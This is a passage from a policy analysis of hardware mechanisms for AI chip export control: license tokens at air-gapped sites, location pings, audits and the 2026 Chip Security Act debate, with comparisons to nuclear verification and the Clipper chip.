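Exempting such a laboratory does little harm to export controls, because the laboratory is unlikely to smuggle its chips to China. The exemption would do much more harm to an agreement to limit AI training. A site with 20,000 H100s can do 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about six days. Rival states would have to assume that the other side was using its exempt sites to exceed the limit, and a state could evade the agreement by declaring more of its data centers secret.

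| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the authority can stop | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-carried tokens | A disc of tokens | Device IDs, when the chips change | Every chip, once stored tokens run out | That the issuer keeps sending tokens |
| Sealed local issuer | A box, then new quotas | Nothing | Every chip, once the quota runs out | That the box hides no transmitter |
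| One-way link | Tokens at any time | Nothing | Every chip, once its tokens run out | That incoming data carries no attack |
| Landmark server inside | A sealed server | A short summary, or nothing until an inspection | Nothing, unless it also issues licenses | That it records only what both sides agreed |
| Audit | Inspectors | A list of chips found and missing | Nothing by itself | That inspectors keep secrets |
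| Sworn statement | Nothing | One signed statement | Nothing by itself | That its own records are right |
| Exemption | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

### Supplying 20,000 chips

Suppose a site runs 20,000 H100s at full speed, and the chips keep their remaining allowance when the power goes off. On a random day, the authority decides to stop issuing licenses to the site.

| Supply | Hand deliveries a year | Average delay | Longest delay | Most operations during the longest delay |
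|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-day token per chip each time | 12 | 15 days | 30 days | 5 × 10^25 |
| Three 30-day tokens per chip each time | 4 | 45 days | 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| A one-year token | 1 | 183 days | 365 days | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| Weekly tokens through a one-way link | None | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Under the formula for the revocation delay, only the total license time inside the building matters, so three 30-day tokens give the site as much freedom as one 90-day token. The schedule in the first row leaves too little slack in practice, since 20,000 chips would sit idle if a courier arrived two days late. The site would want a spare token for each chip, which would make the longest delay 60 days.

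Suppose governments announce a six-month pause in AI development on March 10. A site that loaded 30-day tokens on March 1 can run for another 21 days, enough for about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and then stays off until September. A site that loaded one-year tokens on January 1 can run through the whole pause, doing up to 3.2 × 10^26 operations, and still has almost four months of license time left when the pause ends.

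Under Petrie's basic design, a chip loses the rest of its token at every power cut, which makes one-year tokens even worse. For a chip that restarts about once a month, the issuer would have to supply about 12 tokens a year. An owner who then found a way to avoid restarts could run the chip for 12 years on them. With 30-day tokens, the same chip would need about 19 a year, which add up to only 19 months.

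An authority that couldn't wait for tokens to run out could order the site to unplug its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking this from outside by measuring the data center's power draw, accounting for backup generators, and perhaps using thermal imaging. If the site has 20,000 H100 PCIe cards at 350 watts each, switching them off cuts demand by seven megawatts, not counting cooling. That drop is easy to see if the building contains little else. If other computers share the site, the drop is harder to interpret, and unplugging the whole site would shut them down too.

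### What else can come in with a token

Carrying discs into an isolated site can infect its computers with malicious code. In 2008 a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East introduced code that spread to classified US networks. Every token delivery carries a similar risk, and the 30-day schedule requires 12 times as many deliveries as the one-year schedule.

Tokens are easier to check than most files because they all have the same length and format. A simple program on a separate computer could discard anything that wasn't a correctly signed token, then write the remaining tokens to a new write-once disc. Firmware updates are harder to check because they contain code that the chips will run. CNAS's operating license would require current firmware, and the flexHEG proposal suggests updates every three months, so an isolated site would regularly have to bring in code it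 couldn't fully inspect.

The issuer could send only one disc a year and still limit the revocation delay to about 30 days. It could deliver 12 months of tokens in January, with each month's batch encrypted with a different 16-byte key, and release one key a month. An employee could write down the 32-character key over the telephone, carry it inside and type it in.

### When the issuer wants proof of use

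Petrie's remedy for stockpiling is to use signed statements that chips have used their earlier tokens. At an air-gapped site, the courier who brings in new tokens would also have to carry these statements out. If each statement took 100 bytes, 20,000 chips would produce two megabytes of outbound data every month.

The signed statements reveal how much the site uses its chips. They are also hard for a security officer to approve, because many signature methods include a random value. One message can therefore have a great many valid signatures, and a dishonest chipmaker could choose among them to hide data.

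A sealed local box could check the statements and release one sentence, such as "every chip has used its tokens up to number 12." It could sign with a method that allows only one valid signature per message, so the signature couldn't carry hidden data. The site would still disclose something, but a person could read all of it before it left. Alternatively, an inspector could read the counts on site.

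### What Nvidia already does for isolated customers

Nvidia licenses some of its software in much the same way. Its vGPU software lets several virtual machines share a chip, and Nvidia offers customers a local license server that has no connection to the company. Nvidia's *Integrating License Services* describes the setup. The customer creates a license server on Nvidia's website and registers its on-site machine there, then downloads a license file and uploads it to that machine by hand.

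The local server lends licenses to computers at the site and takes them back when the computers finish using them. The license file is valid for three years after it is downloaded. Since version 15.0 of the software, a computer on an air-gapped network can also use a license file installed directly on it, without any server.

So Nvidia already supports both hand-carried licenses and an issuer inside the perimeter. But these licenses are for software, and a customer who cheated would only avoid a fee. Nvidia tells customers to set the local server's clock accurately, but an enforcement scheme couldn't let the owner control the clock. A three-year term is also far too long for an export control, since 20,000 H100s could do almost 2 × 10^27 operations in that time.

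Licensing can require an isolated site to install new code, even when the license itself is only a small file. For example, customers moving to version 18 of the vGPU software have to upgrade their local server first, or licensing may fail.

Some Nvidia software stops working when its license runs out. Nvidia's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation* describes a 60-day evaluation license for software that manages connections between chips. When the license expires, other programs can't use the software's control interface until someone installs a new license file. This is close to how a license-only chip would work, but the expired license blocks a management tool and leaves the chips running.

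### What nuclear inspectors do at secret sites

Arms control offers better evidence about owners who might cheat. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), some treaties required the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to declare the number, types and locations of all the weapons they limited. Each side then checked the other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurements. Rival militaries therefore let each other's inspectors count weapons at some of their most sensitive bases.

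Inspectors of civilian nuclear programs also visit sites that hold secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency leaves seals and cameras between visits, much as an authority could seal a landmark server. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have accepted, the agency can usually request access with 24 hours' notice, and sometimes two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. The state can limit what inspectors see to protect sensitive information. With 24 hours' notice, an AI chip site could bring back a few dozen missing chips, but probably not thousands from another country.

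Counting chips is less informative than counting missiles, because a missile in its silo isn't being used, while a chip in its rack could be training a forbidden model. Chips are also harder than silos to find by satellite, since 20,000 of them fit in about 2,500 servers, which could be in any large data center.

About 300 sensor stations monitor nuclear test bans without anyone having to enter a secret test site. They detect the sound waves of an explosion and the particles it releases into the air. A large training run has no comparable signature detectable across a continent. Only someone who already knows which building to watch would notice its power draw and heat, so the authority would still need a registry of where the chips went.

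## Who would accept each design, and how could each be abused or fail?

A registry of chip locations would interest spies, commercial rivals and future governments as well as the officials who keep it. A license issuer would have more power, because it could stop chips from working after their owners had paid for them. Much of the debate over the Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, is about whether it would create the power to shut off chips as well as the power to track them.

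### How officials could misuse each power

Suppose an American official wants to pressure an allied country in a trade dispute, and the country's data centers contain 100,000 American AI chips.

If the 100,000 chips are reporting chips, the official knows where they are, who runs them and perhaps how busy they are. The official could leak this information to an American competitor, open an investigation on a pretext or hold up the country's next order, but the chips would keep working.

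If the chips are license-only, the official could threaten to stop the tokens. With 30-day tokens and one spare for each chip, the country would have 30 to 60 days to give in. Refusing an export license blocks only new purchases, but refusing tokens would disable chips the country already owns. At $37,500 a chip, the price in the smuggling deal with Russia, the threat would cover $3.75 billion of equipment, plus every service that runs on it.

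Even if the official never carried out the threat, buyers would consider it when choosing a supplier. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, argues that requiring location verification could push countries toward other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Buyers have more reason to fear an off-switch than a location check.

Misused information is harder to put right than a refused token, though. An owner notices a refusal as soon as the chips stop and can appeal, and the issuer can sign a new token in seconds. If someone copies a location record, the owner may never learn of it, and nobody can take the copy back. A file showing where every exported AI chip is and who uses it would help an enemy choose which data centers to break into or, in a war, which to bomb.

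Owners will weigh the designs differently. A large cloud company that already sends Nvidia detailed telemetry has more to fear from an off-switch than from timed challenges. A defense ministry already depends on its own government, so it might prefer license tokens from that government to any system that reports where its chips are. The ministry would probably refuse both designs if a foreign government ran them.

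### What happens when a server fails?

If a landmark server fails for three days, the authority misses three days of checks. A smuggler who knew about the failure could ship chips to Shenzhen during it, but the authority would detect the move once the server was working again, because the chips couldn't answer quickly from there.

False alarms may be a bigger problem for reporting. If the authority checks a million chips once a month and one check in a thousand fails because of a bad connection, it will get 1,000 false alarms a month. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, assumes that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need 10 more full-time employees to carry out the Act. If they did nothing else, each would have 100 false alarms a month to clear, and they could miss real smuggling among them.

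When a license issuer fails, chips stop once their current tokens run out. The table shows how many would stop, assuming the chips ran constantly and had started their current tokens on evenly spread days.

| Tokens | After 3 days | After 10 days | After 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, no spare | 43% | All | All |
| 7 days, one spare | None | 43% | All |
| 30 days, no spare | 10% | 33% | All |
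| 30 days, one spare | None | None | 43% |

The last column is the length of the US government shutdown that began in October 2025. Officials would presumably keep a license server running through a shutdown, but renewals that needed a person's approval could still pile up.

Even the smaller percentages could be serious, since a few halted chips can stall a whole training run.

A chip receives no new license whether its issuer has broken down or refused it, so a license reserve that keeps the chip running through an outage also delays the effect of a refusal. Reporting alone doesn't create this tradeoff, because the chip keeps running in either case.

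The issuer could also lose its signing key, for instance in a fire that destroyed the only copies. With Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer could release new firmware containing a different public key. His 2025 off-switch has the public key wired into the chip, so every chip that relied on the lost key would stop working permanently once its allowance ran out. Backup copies of the key prevent this, but each one increases the risk of theft.

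### Which safeguards help?

A grace period lets a chip run for a while after its last token expires, perhaps at reduced speed. Like a spare token, it also gives smugglers extra days of use.

A backup issuer would be more selective. A court or an allied government could hold its own key and sign short-lived emergency tokens when the main issuer was down, but only for chips the main issuer hadn't refused. The backup would need an up-to-date list of refusals, and owners would need some assurance that it would act even when the main issuer claimed nothing was wrong.

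Requiring several signatures protects against both theft and outages if the designers choose the numbers well. The chip stores the public key of each signer and accepts a token once enough signatures check out. Suppose each signer is unreachable on 1 percent of days, and a thief has a 2 percent chance of stealing each key during the chip's life. If these events are independent, the rules compare like this:

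| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of no new tokens on a given day | Chance that a thief can forge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only signer's | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| All five | 1 | 4.9% | 3 in a billion |
| Any three of five | 3 | 0.001% | 0.008% |
| Any one of five | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 9.6% |

If the aim is to keep one government from stopping the chips, requiring three of five signers is far better than relying on a single signer in every column. The real advantage would be smaller, since all five signers might run the same flawed software, and five allied governments might refuse together.

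Requiring several parties to sign license tokens doesn't help much if one government can control the firmware. An American law or court order might compel Nvidia, an American company, to sign firmware that accepts tokens without the other parties' signatures. Owners could decline to install it, unless the scheme required them to keep their firmware up to date, as CNAS's operating license would. Foreign buyers would therefore want several parties to sign firmware updates as well, which the flexHEG proposals include.

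As a similar safeguard for reporting, the authority could encrypt its location records so that two bodies, such as the Commerce Department and a court, had to cooperate to open them.

Limiting what chips report protects privacy more, because the authority can't leak data it never received. An owner could keep the full log of timed challenges and send the authority only a monthly count of failures. The authority would then miss some useful patterns, such as chips moving between companies within the same permitted country. Owners would also need control over software updates, since an update could add fields to the report.

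Publishing a design lets outsiders look for hidden fields and flaws before an authority relies on it. The benefit is clearest for reporting, where the owner's main worry is what the software sends. Publishing a license check also shows an owner who wants to break it where to start, but secrecy offers only limited protection because that owner has the chip and plenty of time to study it.

### The Clipper chip

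Critics of chip controls often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. Each chip sent an extra block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, that let the government recover the encryption key and listen in. The plan split each chip's key between two federal agencies so that neither could listen alone, but this did not satisfy Clipper's critics, partly because both agencies belonged to the same government.

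In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that users of the Clipper chip could send a forged access field and still get the encryption, which kept the government from using the backdoor. The receiving chip tested the field with a 16-bit checksum, so about one random forgery in 65,536 would pass, and a computer could keep trying until one did. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy mistakenly describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

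So Clipper is good evidence that an owner who holds a device can defeat a control built into it, and that a secret design can hide a basic mistake from its sponsors. It is weaker evidence for the danger the Center emphasizes, which is that strangers will take over such a control. The Center warns that attackers could use a chip security mechanism to find or disable chips in sensitive government and military systems.

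CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, replies that Clipper existed to read private communications, whereas a timed challenge can't read a chip's data or see its work. It also says that a software update would be enough and that companies would run the checks openly. This is a good answer for pings, but it doesn't cover the registry of locations and users that makes them useful. An intruder could copy that registry without touching a chip.

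The Center also objects to the offline licensing described in the 2024 RAND report, arguing that malicious actors could make every American chip useless. Stealing the issuer's key wouldn't let them do that, because tokens can only start chips. An attacker would have to keep the issuer offline until the owners' tokens ran out, use false theft reports to trick it into refusing honest owners, or steal the manufacturer's firmware key, which is already a danger. If tokens lasted 30 days and owners kept a spare, the issuer would have at least a month to recover from an attack on its servers.

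### Nvidia and the chip industry

Nvidia has publicly maintained that its chips contain "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware." heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* also quotes the company's description of a kill switch as "an open invitation to disaster." License-only chips conflict with that position.

Nvidia's objection to hardware backdoors may not extend to reporting chips. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors, and that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop." Nvidia has since built Fleet Intelligence and made it compulsory for some foreign customers.

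In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Nvidia apparently told a member of Congress something different in private. MIT Technology Review interviewed Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, on November 12, 2026. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him they could implement the Act's measures. They never put this in writing, but he described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

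Foster wants the bill to pass, and his is the only account of those conversations. But he is a former physicist who has designed chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the engineering, and his account fits both the H100 prototype and Nvidia's earlier statement. The SIA is right that nobody has tested pings on millions of chips whose owners might cheat, but calling the approach "infeasible" is much harder to defend. CAIS Action Fund complains that trade associations want proof at global scale before any mandate, when such proof would require the deployment they oppose.

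At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, senators from both parties asked Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company in Epoch AI's count (full exchange in Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules.

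He also told senators that Nvidia couldn't fully track its chips after selling them, according to InternetUA's *Глава Nvidia визнав, що компанія не може відстежувати всі продані ШІ-чипи* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the hearing. Foster was describing what Nvidia could build, so the two statements don't conflict.

Nvidia has commercial as well as technical reasons for its position. It sells to governments and companies that could buy elsewhere, and a failed license server would stop their machines. It also earns money on chips that smugglers later divert. Supporters of the Act emphasize this revenue, but customers' fear of losing their machines better explains why Nvidia objects much more strongly to kill switches than to monitoring.

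### China's objections

At the end of July 2025, China accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips, including technology for tracking them and shutting them down remotely. Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for sale in China under the export rules. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported the following week that Washington was exploring better location tracking, through software or physical changes.

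Nvidia denied the accusation. A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, raised a fair objection to the claim about remote shutdown, asking how a processor with no network connection of its own could receive the command. The objection wouldn't apply to license-only chips, which stop by default and need no command. The H20 was not known to stop by default, but a Chinese buyer who reads the American proposals has reason to ask whether the next chip will.

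China continued to object to the legislation in July 2026, when it denounced an effort to add three chip measures to the annual American defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It has little reason to accept either design from Washington, because a reporting chip would help the United States find smuggled hardware, and a license issuer under American control could stop chips that China had bought legally from working. Issuing licenses jointly would only partly address the second objection.

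### What supporters want

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Huizenga, Foster and others from both parties introduced a House version. Location verification gained support two months later, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring it, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

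CAIS Action Fund agrees with O'Gara and colleagues that a government able to locate chips could keep selling to countries where smuggling is likely. It adds that restricting those sales would push these countries toward Chinese suppliers. A buyer in Malaysia might accept location checks, since the alternative could be getting no chips.

When Foster first described his plans to Reuters, he wanted rules both to track chips and to keep them from starting without proper authorization under export controls. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year requiring licenses to operate advanced AI chips, so he evidently doesn't regard the Chip Security Act as a licensing bill.

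### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on March 26, 2026. On June 28, Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the defense bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, and Huizenga's text accepts four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
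- periodic statements by an American company, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip hasn't reached a forbidden country

The mechanism has to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has diverted the chip. A basic license doesn't do that, since the front company in Malaysia could keep collecting tokens for chips in Shenzhen. A license that depended on a location check would meet the requirement, but only because of that check.

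The first rules under the bill may use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. If Commerce accepted the SIA's view, it could rule out pings and settle for audits and company statements. Nvidia's private admission, if Foster reported it accurately, would make that decision hard to justify.

Commerce could also apply different rules to different regions and buyers. It might accept a sworn statement from a large American cloud company and demand pings from a new reseller in Malaysia. The amendment covers only chips meant for data centers, whereas the 2025 draft would have covered high-end gaming cards, according to heise online.

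#### A record of every exported chip

The amendment would let Commerce keep a record of each exported AI chip's location and current user. Commerce could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply this information.

One supporter, CAIS Action Fund, wrote of an earlier text that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. The June text conflicts with that assurance because it also lets Commerce collect locations when nothing has gone wrong. Commerce doesn't have to keep a record of locations, but it wouldn't need evidence of smuggling to start one.

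The amendment applies the confidentiality provisions of the 2018 export control law, which generally keep such information from the public. It doesn't say how long Commerce may keep the record. Owners get some protection against false alarms, because any rule requiring reports of failed checks must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

#### Does the bill forbid a kill switch?

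The June text of the Act doesn't support CAIS Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Under its rules of construction, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area.

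A law that doesn't order an official to do something can still leave the official free to do it under some other power. Under the earlier wording that CAIS Action Fund quotes, the bill may not be construed as requiring such mechanisms, but an official could also still require them under another power.

The gap matters because of two other provisions. The rules of construction also preserve all of Commerce's existing enforcement powers under export law. Within two years, Commerce would have to study possible improvements, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and could then make some of them mandatory. A license that keeps an unapproved owner from running a chip fits that description well.

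The supporters' reading has some basis. The original Senate bill, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy quotes it, told officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which sounds much more like a kill switch. The June amendment doesn't include that phrase. Commerce would also have to prioritize limiting confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when designing improvements. A court might take this as a sign that Congress didn't want chips to stop working.

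The bill doesn't require a kill switch, but it leaves open whether Commerce could require one later. Supporters who want to rule that out could add language saying that the Secretary "may not require" one.

For the next few years, though, the bill clearly favors reporting. If the president signed it on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its first recommendations by late July 2027 and issue final rules by the end of that year. The first study of improvements would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would have up to two more years to act on it. License-only chips could therefore arrive around 2030, if a future Secretary wanted them and the courts agreed.

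### The defense bill in December 2026

The Act's best chance of becoming law is through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and the Senate Armed Services Committee passed its own.

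Smuggling then became a political scandal. In November, Huang resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia later reinstated him. On November 30, days before Huang was due to testify, Nvidia announced a larger export-control program that included the Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud companies (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

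On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The bills are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

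Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three. She described the tracking measure as tagging chips that leave the United States so officials can tell which country they go to. That is a reporting system, and she didn't mention stopping the chips.

As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days. They could still change the rules of construction or the power to keep a record of chip locations.
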